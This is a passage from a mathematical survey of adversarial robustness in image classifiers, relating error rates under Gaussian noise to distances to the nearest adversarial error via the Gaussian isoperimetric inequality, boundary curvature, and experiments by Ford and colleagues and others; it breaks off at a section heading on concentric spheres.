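Franceschi and colleagues proved their results for nonlinear classifiers under a similarly weak condition. They require the boundary near the image to stay between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image. The boundary may be jagged between the planes, and the condition need only hold with high probability. For Gaussian noise, this puts μ between Φ(−(1 + γ)r/σ) and Φ(−(1 − γ)r/σ), apart from the small chance that a noisy point lands outside the region where the condition holds. In the example with radius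 100, γ is about 0.66, so these bounds are loose.

### Error regions that noise cannot find

An error set can also be a small ball. Suppose that the only errors near a CIFAR-10 image fill a ball of radius 1 whose closest point is 0.233 away. An attacker needs a perturbation no longer than before. But the farthest point of the ball is only 2.233 from the image, while almost every noise vector at σ = 0.1 is longer than 5.3. The probability that the noise lands in the ball is below 10⁻⁶⁵⁰, and even a billion such balls at the same distance would not make the noise error rate noticeable. Even if every point between 0.01 and 5 away from the image were an error, Gaussian noise would land on one less than once in ten trillion tries.

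Theorem 2 excludes such regions by assumption, since a ball of radius 1 has κ = 1. The evidence so far is against real networks having small isolated balls. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between pairs of inputs with the same predicted label in CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. Some pairs consisted of an ordinary photograph and an image that an attack had pushed into the same class. They tried three kinds of pair, with 1,000 of each, and always found a path that stayed within the class. Adversarial examples in CaffeNet therefore belong to the same large region as ordinary images of the class they are mistaken for, although a connected region can still have thin arms.

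In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the nearest error they could for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. On an ordinary network, perturbations of length 0.25 in the tenth direction alone cut accuracy from 95% to about 10%. The boundary was also close in random directions between the 50 axes, at least where it lay within the valid range of pixel values.

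One small ball cannot produce that pattern. The squared cosines between a set of perpendicular directions and any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so a ball of radius 1 at distance 0.233 can meet at most two perpendicular lines through the image. To meet 50, a ball needs a radius nearly 100 times its distance. Even then, 50 directions are too few to determine what happens in all 3,072, and noise can still miss the errors. For example, a ball of radius 10 at distance 0.1 can meet 50 perpendicular lines, but noise at σ = 0.1 would have to move the image about 18 standard deviations toward the ball's center to enter it.

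### How curved trained networks are

Researchers usually measure the boundary's curvature by finding a point on it and computing the principal curvatures there from the second derivatives of the difference between two class scores. Fawzi and colleagues did this in a 2017 study for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images. The large majority of the principal curvatures were close to zero, but a few were large, some positive and some negative.

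Different images shared many of these directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and kept the leading 200. For LeNet, the component of an adversarial perturbation along these 200 directions had 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for random noise. The network also tolerated noise much better when they removed these directions from the noise. Random noise therefore lies mostly along flat directions, where the half-space model should work best. This fits the estimate above, but it does not prove that the remaining curvatures have a small sum. In the example, an average curvature of 0.01 changed the error rate by a factor of more than 100, but it would be barely visible on a plot scaled to the largest curvatures.

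Decision boundaries are not always this flat. *Exponential expressivity* found that in networks with random weights, some of the boundary's principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth.

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, and found that the loss, as a function of the input image, was much flatter after adversarial training. They then used CURE (curvature regularization), which penalizes the curvature of the loss directly during otherwise ordinary training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that such penalties give robustness comparable to adversarial training with less computation. Flattening helps because a loss with a small slope and little curvature cannot rise quickly, so the image has to move farther before the label changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also note that a curved boundary is not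 in general easier to attack than a flat one at the same distance.

Later measurements agree about the effect of adversarial training:

- *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training lowered a normalized measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude. A penalty on the size of the gradient lowered it slightly more than adversarial training did.
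- *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) found significantly higher boundary curvature in standard classifiers than in robust ones, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
- Paiton and colleagues measured curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 images, at up to ten boundary points each, and found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. The difference was large in directions that an attack had chosen and smaller in random ones. Every boundary point had bends of both signs.

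The sign of the total curvature matters most for the noise error rate, and published results on it conflict. The 2017 study and Paiton and colleagues both describe an average curvature that tends to be negative near natural images. Under the 2017 study's formula, negative curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image, yet a table in the same study lists a positive average for 97% of the LeNet images and 94% of the NiN images. Paiton and colleagues remark that the boundary point nearest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. This is true of a boundary that wraps around the image, since a tighter wrap would bring another part of it closer, so negative curvature in their convention should mean that the boundary bulges toward the image. The average curvature does seem to favor one sign consistently, because a detector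 that Fawzi and colleagues based on the sign distinguished original photographs from minimally perturbed ones with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. Whether this tendency makes noise tests too optimistic or too pessimistic is still open.

Paiton and colleagues also dispute the formulas behind earlier measurements, which they tested on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one over the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by up to 150,000 where the correct value was 0.1. As printed, it leaves out a step that scales the gradient to length 1. The 2017 study prints the same projection, so its curvature values are reliable only if the code included that step. The objection to the formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* looks much weaker. The errors Paiton and colleagues list for it equal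 the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, which is exactly what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce. An error of that size hardly matters with 3,072 dimensions.

A more basic difficulty is that most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Researchers therefore compare gradients a small distance apart or, as Paiton and colleagues did, train networks with smooth units. Both methods measure how the boundary bends only close to one point, but Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 moves an image more than 5 units to the side, and the curvature measured at the nearest error may not persist that far.

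## What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality proves for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, requires no assumption about the boundary, unlike the results on curvature, which apply only to boundaries that bend gently. It limits how far most noisy copies of an image can be from the nearest error, and the limit depends only on the noise scale σ and the noise error rate μ. The clean image may be much closer to an error or much farther away.

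### The inequality and the median bound

Take a clean point x₀, Gaussian noise z of scale σ, and any error set E with noise error rate μ. For every distance ε ≥ 0,

$$\Pr\left[\,x_0+z \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of } E\,\right] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The left side is the share of noisy copies that are already errors or that an attacker could turn into errors with a further change of length at most ε. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, because the points within ε of a half-space form another half-space whose boundary is ε closer to x₀. So among all error sets with the same μ, a half-space has the smallest share of noisy copies within ε of it.

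E can be any set to which the Gaussian assigns a probability, so the theorem covers neural networks, decision trees and any other fixed rule that a computer can run. The dimension n does not appear in it. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, it gives these minimum shares:

| Distance ε | Share of noisy points within ε of an error, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 37% |
| 0.233 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
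| 0.4 | 95% |
| 0.465 | 99% |

Ford and colleagues use the row for 50%. Let m be the median distance from a noisy point to its nearest error. The right side of the inequality reaches one half when Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ = 0, so

$$m \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) \qquad \text{for } \mu < \tfrac12 .$$

If μ is one half or more, m is zero. The right-hand side is the half-space formula, but here it bounds the distance from a typical noisy point to the nearest error. At least a share 1 − μ of noisy points lie within twice that bound of an error, which is why at least 99% of the points are within 0.465.

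These distances are much smaller than the spread of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, two independent noisy copies of an image are typically σ√(2n), or about 7.8, apart. A typical noisy copy is therefore about that far from any particular error found by random sampling, yet half of all copies have some error within 0.23.

### Why half-spaces spread least

In the classical isoperimetric problem, the shape that encloses a given area of the plane with the shortest boundary is a disc. Equivalently, among regions of equal area, a disc gains the least area when all of them expand outwards by the same width. The Gaussian version replaces area with Gaussian probability, so a region's position matters as well as its shape.

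A calculation in two dimensions, with σ = 1, shows why a disc no longer gains the least probability when widened. A disc around the centre with a probability of 1% has a radius of 0.14. Widening it by 1 raises the probability to 48%, because the added ring covers the most likely part of the plane. The same widening raises the region outside a large circle from 1% to 13%, and a half-plane from 1% to only 9%.

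Sudakov and Tsirel'son (1974), in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures*, and Borell (1975) proved the inequality independently. Both proofs start from Paul Lévy's older theorem that, among sets of equal area on the surface of a sphere, the ones that spread least are caps, the pieces sliced off by a flat cut. Aubrun (2020), in *Gaussian concentration*, gives a short version of the argument, which treats a Gaussian distribution as the projection of a uniform distribution on a very high-dimensional sphere.

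Suppose we pick a point uniformly at random on the sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, where N is far larger than n. Its first n coordinates behave almost exactly like independent standard normal variables. This follows from the thin shell described earlier. A Gaussian vector in N dimensions already has a length very close to √N, so fixing the length at √N hardly affects any small group of coordinates.

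We lift E onto the sphere by taking every point whose projection falls in E. The lifted set covers a share μ of the surface, up to an error that vanishes as N grows. A half-space with the same probability lifts to a cap. If we widen both sets by ε along the surface, then by Lévy's theorem the widened lifted set covers at least as much of the surface as the widened cap.

The last step is to project back to n dimensions. Projection never increases distances, so every point of the widened set projects to a point within ε of E. The widened cap projects to a half-space whose edge has moved by almost exactly ε, because such a large sphere is nearly flat over that distance. As N tends to infinity, the approximations become exact, which proves the inequality for σ = 1. Other values of σ follow by measuring lengths in units of σ.

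Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, derives the theorem in another way, from an inequality that Antoine Ehrhard proved in the early 1980s. Give each set A the number h(A) = Φ⁻¹(probability of A), the end of the half-line that has the same probability as A. For two sets A and B and a weight λ between 0 and 1, let λA + (1 − λ)B be the set of all points λa + (1 − λ)b with a in A and b in B. Ehrhard's inequality is

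$$h\big(\lambda A+(1-\lambda)B\big)\;\ge\;\lambda\,h(A)+(1-\lambda)\,h(B).$$

Let x₀ be the origin and σ = 1. Let A be E scaled by 1/λ, and let B be the ball of radius ε/(1 − λ) around the origin. The combined set is then exactly the set of points within ε of E. As λ approaches 1, A shrinks back to E, and the first term tends to Φ⁻¹(μ). B grows so large that h(B) is close to the ball's radius, so the second term tends to ε. Applying Φ to both sides gives the isoperimetric inequality.

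Ehrhard's proof required both sets to be convex, but an error set may not be convex. Latała extended the inequality to pairs where only one set is convex, which is enough here because the ball is convex. *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) states the inequality for all measurable sets.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of distances. If a point moves by some length, its distance to E changes by at most that length. Tel Aviv University's *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (2005) shows that the isoperimetric inequality is equivalent to saying that every quantity with this property is at least as concentrated across Gaussian samples as a single Gaussian coordinate. The distance to the nearest error therefore has a standard deviation of at most σ across the noisy copies of an image, and for 99% of the copies it stays within 2.6σ of one common value. At σ = 0.1 that is within 0.26, although the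 noise moves each copy about 5.54. Since the distance is zero for a share μ of the copies, it cannot be large for most of the others.

### Noisy points and the clean image

The inequality gives no comparable bound for the clean image. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the errors are all points more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image. Noise lengths in 3,072 dimensions have a median of about 5.54 and a standard deviation of about σ/√2, or 0.07. A length of 5.71 is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, so μ is about 1%. A noisy point of median length needs to move only 0.16 farther out to become an error, which is well within the limit of 0.233. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, more than 24 times the distance given by the half-space formula.

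On its own, an error rate of μ = 1% at this noise scale proves only that the clean image's nearest error is at most 5.71 away. If every error were farther than that, only noise vectors longer than 5.71 could cause one, and fewer than 1% of noise vectors are that long. The nearest error can be arbitrarily close, since noise can miss a tiny error region right next to the image.

The table compares four error sets, all with σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072. The ball in the third row is the bulging error set from the discussion of curvature.

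| Error set | μ | Limit for the median noisy point | Median noisy point to nearest error | Clean image to nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1% | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Everything beyond 5.71 | 1% | 0.233 | 0.16 | 5.71 |
| Ball of radius 100 | 0.006% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.233 |
| Half-space plus a speck 0.01 from the image | 1% | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.01 |

With a half-space, noise moves as many copies of an image towards the boundary as away from it, so the median noisy copy is exactly as far from an error as the clean image is. In the other rows, these distances differ because the noisy copies all lie in a shell far from the clean image, where the error set has a different shape. Ford and colleagues claim only that errors in Gaussian noise logically imply "small adversarial perturbations of noisy images", and distances from clean images have to be measured separately.

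### What robustness at noisy points requires

The median bound also works in reverse. If the median noisy point is at least ε from any error, then

$$\mu \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

At σ = 0.1, a classifier whose median noisy point is 0.5 from the nearest error can therefore fail on at most 3 noisy points in 10 million. At σ = 0.25, the same distance allows an error rate of up to 2.3%. More generally, if a share s of the noisy points has no error within ε, then μ is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − ε/σ). For example, if 90% of the noisy points at σ = 0.1 have no error within 0.2, the noise error rate is at most 0.05%.

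In this sense, robustness to worst-case changes guarantees a low error rate in noise, provided the robustness is measured at noisy points. Ford and colleagues apply the result to adversarial training and write that better robustness leads to better performance under large random noise, as it "must" under the inequality. Robustness at the clean image does not guarantee a low error rate in noise. If every point more than 5.3 from the clean image is an error, no change up to 5.3 causes an error, but noise at σ = 0.1 causes one 99.97% of the time.

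A low noise error rate does not guarantee robustness at noisy points either, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the median distance to an error. An error set could consist of parallel flat sheets spaced 0.02 apart, each a millionth as thick as that spacing. Noise would land in a sheet about once in a million tries, yet no point would be more than 0.01 from an error. At this error rate, the theorem permits a median distance of up to 0.475. Reducing errors in noise raises this limit but does not necessarily raise the actual median distance.

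Even after training on noise, a network can have errors close to the noisy copies of many images. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.1. For roughly 40% of the test images, the network misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. At least half of the noisy copies of each of those images must therefore lie within 0.31 of an error.

### How close trained networks come to the limit

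Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the largest distance to an error that the inequality allows. They used three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on clean images, one on images with Gaussian noise and one adversarially, and two ImageNet networks, one trained on clean images and one on images with Gaussian noise. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy to look for the closest error, and took the median distance.

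They plotted the results in two ways, with one dot per image and the theoretical limit as a line. One set of plots fixes σ at 0.1 and compares the median distance with the image's error rate. The other compares the median distance with the noise scale at which that error rate reaches 1%, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of 2.33. In all five networks, the relation was already close to optimal. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved the dots mainly along the limit, as the network tolerated more noise before reaching a 1% error rate and the distances grew accordingly. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had earlier made a similar comparison between three networks and an optimal bound, on artificial data drawn from spheres.

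If the networks are this close to the limit, an adversarial defence cannot move errors much farther from noisy points unless it also lowers μ, the error rate in noise. However, PGD gives only upper bounds on these distances, so the true medians may be lower and the networks may have more room for improvement than the plots suggest.

The limit also provides a partial check on the attack. The true median distance can't exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so a measured median clearly above this limit proves that the attack missed closer errors. A median below the limit doesn't prove that the attack worked. The check also needs an accurate estimate of μ. With 1,000 noisy copies, a true error rate of 1% typically produces estimates between 0.4% and 1.6%, which at σ = 0.1 put the limit anywhere from 0.27 down to 0.21.

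Closeness to the limit may suggest that the boundary is nearly flat. Mossel and Neeman, in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*, prove a result of this type for sets with a probability of one half. A set's Gaussian surface area is the rate at which its probability grows as the set begins to widen. If this is within δ of the smallest possible value, some half-space differs from the set only on a region whose probability is at most a constant times roughly the fourth root of δ. The constant does not depend on the dimension. An earlier theorem by Andrea Cianchi and colleagues has a better rate, the square root of δ, but its constant is unspecified and depends on the dimension, which makes the theorem hard to use for images.

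Neither theorem applies directly to the experiment by Ford and colleagues, who measured median distances, mostly at error rates far below one half. Even a theorem that did apply would only show that the error set is close to a half-space in probability, and Gaussian noise puts almost no probability on the region around the clean image. For example, the ball of radius 100 in the table is so close to the limit that no such experiment could distinguish it from a half-space, yet the half-space formula gives the wrong distance from the clean image to the ball.

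### Heavy noise and the correct label

The theorem holds for any set E, so it needs no assumption about labels. The convention that noise never changes the correct label matters for interpreting a nearby "error". If a lightly noised cat picture is still clearly a cat, and a further change of length 0.23 makes the classifier answer "dog", the resulting picture is an adversarial example by any reasonable standard.

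When the noise is heavy, the same calculation can give nearby errors that hardly count as mistakes. In the old demonstration, MNIST digits at σ = 1 were barely readable, and the average error rate was 49%. At that rate, half of a digit's noisy copies must lie within 0.025 of the error set, although the noise itself has a length of about 28. Any classifier that uses more than one label must switch between them somewhere, and a switch among unreadable images is at most a minor flaw.

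E can instead exclude unrecognizable copies. The theorem still applies, but with a smaller μ and therefore a looser limit. Suppose that at σ = 0.4 a classifier mislabels 30% of the noisy copies of an image, and that people could recognize the object in only one in thirty of those failures. The median noisy point is within 0.21 of an error if E includes all the failures. If E includes only the recognizable ones, μ falls to 1% and the limit rises to 0.93. Under either definition, the limit becomes uninformative once μ reaches one half, because the median noisy point is then an error itself.

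Heavy noise also pushes pixel values outside the range an image can store. At σ = 0.6, about 40% of mid-grey pixels end up below black or above white, and programs commonly clip them to the nearest valid value. Clipped noise is no longer Gaussian, but the median bound still holds if μ is measured after clipping. Clipping never moves two points farther apart, so if an unclipped noisy point is within ε of a point that clips to an error, the clipped noisy image is within ε of that error.

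## How closely trained image classifiers follow the flat-boundary prediction

The half-space formula, r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), can give a distance that is too high or too low when the boundary curves, so its accuracy for trained networks has to be measured. In the published tests, the distance from a clean image to the nearest error is mostly about what the formula predicts, with some clear exceptions.

### Noise tolerance and nearest errors around clean images

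For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise scale at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies (the 1% noise scale) and the distance from the clean image to the closest error that PGD could find. For a flat boundary, this distance is 2.33 times the 1% noise scale, so a plot of one against the other should follow a straight line.

They tested the same five networks as in their noisy-point measurements. The noise training used scales up to 0.4. The adversarially trained network was a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had published. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network because no suitably robust model was public at the time.

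Most of the results lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the noise scale and the distance to the nearest error on average, but noise training had more effect on the noise scale and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

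PGD may have missed closer errors around this network, but the excess distance could also be real. In a linear classifier with nine equally distant wrong classes, the nearest error is up to a third farther away than the single-boundary formula gives. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increases the number of wrong classes near a CIFAR-10 image, which would make the distance exceed the formula's value.

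A boundary that curves around the image has the same effect. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, which should bring a network closer to the flat-boundary prediction, but it also raises the noise scale at which errors appear. Under the second-order estimate given earlier, the relative deviation at a 1% error rate is about σ/4.65 times the sum of the principal curvatures. A network that reaches this error rate at twice the noise scale therefore needs half the total curvature to stay equally close to the prediction.

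The plots have some limitations:

- PGD searched only within a distance of 1, so the recorded distances stop there. The line reaches 1 at a noise scale of 0.43, and the plots cannot test the formula for images that tolerate more noise than that. The cap can only lower the recorded distances, so it does not explain the adversarially trained network's excess.
- Each dot shows the medians for 50 images, with bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Half of the images lie outside the bars, and an image whose nearest error is far closer than predicted would not show up.
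- Because PGD can overstate r, a dot above the line may reflect a weak attack, whereas a dot below it is a real departure from the formula, apart from sampling error in the noise scale.

Even close agreement would not show that the boundary is a single plane. An attacker can look for more errors by searching only at right angles to the directions already found. Moving at right angles to a plane's normal never reaches the plane, so if each search finds the nearest error exactly, one plane gives only one direction and nine planes give at most nine. Paiton and colleagues found nearby errors in 50 perpendicular directions. If an error set had 50 flat pieces, all equally far from the image and at right angles to one another, the nearest error at μ = 1% would be 3.54σ away, about 50% farther than the 2.33σ for a single plane. Very different error sets can therefore give distances that look similar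 on a plot of medians, so the formula is more useful as a rough predictor of distance than as a test of flatness.

### Two-dimensional slices through the errors

Ford and colleagues also plotted the boundary on planes through three points: a clean image, an error found with random noise, and an error found with PGD. They coloured each point by the class the network assigned to it. In their two main examples, the random error and the PGD error lay in the same connected region, whose edge looked almost straight. In these slices, the PGD error differed from the other errors only in being closer to the clean image.

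In the ImageNet example, a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The half-space formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a PGD search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. The prediction is close, but the boundary can't be exactly flat, because with a flat boundary at 0.189 the network would label about 0.9% of noisy copies as poodles, nine times the observed share.

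The untargeted search found a much closer error, at a distance of 0.024, where the network answered "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the indri boundary were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues don't report how often noisy copies of this image were classified as indri, so the good match for poodles doesn't show how well the formula predicts the nearest error of any class.

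The figures for the CIFAR-10 example are inconsistent. The caption gives σ = 0.04, an error rate of 0.21% and a predicted distance of 0.081, but the flat-boundary formula gives 0.115 for that rate. A distance of 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, so the decimal point in the error rate may be misplaced. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159, which is 1.4 times the predicted distance if the rate is 0.21% and twice the predicted distance if it is 2.1%.

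Other slices look quite different, such as one through a CIFAR-10 image and two random errors. Both errors lie very close to the boundary, but the boundary does not seem to come near the clean image. A flat boundary would look much the same, because random errors point almost at right angles to its normal, so a plane through two of them contains very little of the direction to the nearest error. An ordinary network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies of this image at σ = 0.05, which by the formula puts the boundary 0.106 away. In a plane through two random errors, a flat boundary at that distance would first appear about 1.7 from the image. In a random plane it would typically appear at about 4.2, beyond the typical noise length of 2.77.

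Some of the differences are real departures from the flat-boundary prediction. In one slice, the PGD error and the random error belong to different wrong classes, and the regions do not resemble a half-space. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices near a single image in which the boundary ranges from highly curved to flat, depending on the plane. A straight edge in one chosen slice is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is flat in other directions.

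### Finding the boundary's direction by averaging errors

The average of many random errors indicates where the nearest error is, although a single random error gives almost no information about it. If the boundary is flat, every error has a component of at least r along the normal u, and the rest of the error points in a random direction perpendicular to u. When we average N errors, the component along u stays at least r, while the perpendicular part shrinks like 1/√N.

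For the image with a 1.7% error rate, the average part along u is

$$\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(r/\sigma)}{\mu} \approx 0.05 \times 2.48 \approx 0.124,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The sideways part of a single error has a length of about 2.77. The table shows what happens to the average if the boundary is flat.

| Number of errors averaged | Distance of the average from the clean image | Angle between the average and the normal |
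|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 87° |
| 80 | 0.33 | 68° |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 35° |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 13° |

Ford and colleagues averaged "a large number" of errors under random noise, without giving the exact count. The average lay 0.33 from the clean image, while PGD found an error at 0.12. If the boundary were flat, averaging about 80 errors would give a distance of 0.33. If they averaged thousands, the errors must have shared some sideways direction as well as the direction toward the boundary. This could happen if the boundary bends or if several wrong classes are involved.

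The network classified the clean image correctly with 99.9995% confidence but misclassified the average of the errors with 55.3% confidence. That misclassification is stronger evidence of a flat boundary than the average's distance. If the errors had been scattered in small pockets on all sides of the clean image, their average would have been near that image and probably classified correctly. The low confidence also fits a flat boundary, because the average should then lie only about 0.02 beyond it.

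PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, close to the half-space prediction of 0.106. Moving the image another 0.07 in the same direction raised the network's confidence in the wrong class from 61.4% to 99%, so the error region continues beyond the point PGD found.

### Predicting noise tolerance from the nearest error

Earlier experiments tested the same relation in reverse, using the distance to the nearest error to predict how much random change a network would tolerate. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues tested their √(n/m) rule for semi-random noise. For each image, they divided the length of the smallest fooling perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace by √(n/m) times the length of the smallest one overall, so a result of 1 matches the rule exactly. They averaged the results over 1,000 images for each network.

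When the subspace had a quarter of all dimensions, the average ratios for the four networks were between 1.00 and 1.01. The table covers the smallest subspaces tested, which had 1% of the dimensions. The last column is calculated for a single flat boundary, where the ratio varies only because the subspace is random.

| Network and data | Approximate subspace dimension | Measured result (mean ± standard deviation) | Expected for a flat boundary |
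|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1,500 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1,500 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

The averages are very close to the flat-boundary prediction. On MNIST, the spread is also about what a flat boundary would produce. On ImageNet, the spread is three or four times larger than that, so individual images deviate from the prediction, though usually by less than 10%.

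This is good evidence for the flat-boundary prediction under semi-random noise. The table has no results for purely random noise (m = 1), which Fawzi and colleagues only illustrate with a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F mistakes for an artichoke. Their search method also gives only upper bounds on both lengths, and if it overstates both by a similar factor, the error largely cancels in the ratio.

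Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise two years later. They drew noise uniformly from Lp balls and looked for the radius at which 1.5% of the noisy copies changed label. They predicted this radius by multiplying the distance to the nearest error by √n, a factor that depends on p, and a constant of 0.72 fitted to a linear classifier of MNIST digits. They then applied the prediction to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs without refitting the constant, and it was accurate for every p they tried. For L2 noise, the predicted radius is about 0.51√n times the distance to the nearest error, compared with 0.46√n from the half-space formula at the same error rate.

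The prediction also gives an estimate of how coarsely an image's pixel values can be rounded before the label changes. Rounding to evenly spaced levels acts roughly like uniform noise of at most half a step per pixel. On 8,000 ImageNet photographs, the predicted number of bits per value was a good approximation to the number VGG-19 needed to keep the same label, and most images kept their label with only 3 bits.

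The prediction was less accurate when the noise depended on the picture. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with the same total variance for every image. They expected the noise length at a 15% error rate to be between ½√n and 2√n times the distance to the nearest error. This held for most of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, but images with many white pixels could tolerate more noise than predicted. The prediction assumes that the boundary's normal points in a typical direction relative to the noise. White pixels are often background, and if the network makes little use of the background, noise there hardly moves the image towards the boundary.

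### An MNIST network that thresholds its input

In one adversarially trained network, resistance to small changes and resistance to noise moved in opposite directions. Mądry and colleagues trained it on MNIST to withstand small changes to every pixel. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network:

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
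| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 main directions of variation in the data, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small distortions of the digit's shape | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Its error rate in ordinary Gaussian noise was about seven times as high, 21.8% against 3.1%. Ford and colleagues explain that the network seems to round each pixel to black or white before it looks for a digit, which it can do because most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. With a threshold at 0.5, for example, raising every black pixel by 0.4 has no effect.

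Gaussian noise has no such cap. At σ = 0.3, about 5% of black pixels rise above 0.5, and the threshold turns each of them fully white. A digit with 600 black pixels would get about 30 white specks. The poor result for pepper noise fits this explanation, since a threshold cannot repair overwritten pixels.

A thresholding network violates the assumption behind the half-space formula because its output does not respond in proportion to changes in the input. Many small changes have no effect, while a large change to a few pixels may matter a lot. Adversarial training made the network robust to a capped change in each pixel, but this does not necessarily imply a large L2 distance to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, pixel values are spread over the whole range, so a network cannot rely on thresholding as easily.

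### Tests on later networks

All these experiments used networks from 2019 or earlier. The closest later test is in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023). They replaced a network's boundaries with flat ones, one for each wrong class, and calculated the probability that Gaussian noise crosses at least one of them. Unlike the union bound, this calculation accounts for overlaps between the error regions. They found that the boundaries were far from perpendicular to one another. The distance to the nearest error should therefore exceed the half-space distance by less than a third, which is the maximum for nine wrong classes.

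They compared the calculated rates with counts from 10,000 noisy copies per image. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, including a ResNet-18 and small transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the flat approximation was accurate at small noise scales but less accurate as the noise grew. Among versions of this network trained with a penalty on the gradient, the more robust ones followed the approximation over a wider range of noise scales.

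This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that an adversarially trained network deviated most from the line. However, the two studies used different training methods and also compared networks differently. Han and colleagues compared networks at the same noise scale, whereas Ford and colleagues tested each image at the scale where its error rate reached 1%, and that scale is larger for robust networks. A network can have a flatter boundary than another at any given scale and still deviate more from the line at the larger scale where its error rate reaches 1%.

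Han and colleagues used two versions of the flat approximation. The simpler one uses the slope of the class scores at the clean image. The other averages the scores and slopes over noisy copies of the image, and it predicted the noise error rate slightly better. Averaging accounts for the shift that curvature produces, so this version can predict the rate correctly even when the nearest error is closer or farther than the half-space formula gives. The small difference between the two versions suggests that the shift was modest at the noise scales where both worked well. Han and colleagues did not compare either version with the distances that an attack finds.

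Work on newer kinds of model has measured either errors under noise or distances to the nearest adversarial error, but not both. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests large pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, and DINO v2, which learned from pictures alone. It finds that DINO v2 is more robust to Gaussian noise than a CLIP model of the same architecture and size, but it does not relate this robustness to the nearest adversarial error. Paiton and colleagues measured distances but not noise error rates. There appears to be no published replication of Ford and colleagues' clean-image comparison on large vision transformers, CLIP-type models or recent adversarially trained networks.

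## From test error to adversarial examples: concentration in the data itself

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds how far noisy copies of one image can be from an error. A parallel argument replaces the noise with the distribution of the data. The error rate is then the test error, the share of fresh test images that the classifier gets wrong, and the distance is from a typical test image to the nearest error anywhere. If the data have concentration of measure, meaning that most images lie close to any set that is not too improbable, then most images are near an error even when the test error is small. Because researchers can choose the noise but not the data, this argument has to assume that real images are concentrated in this way.

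### Two concentric spheres

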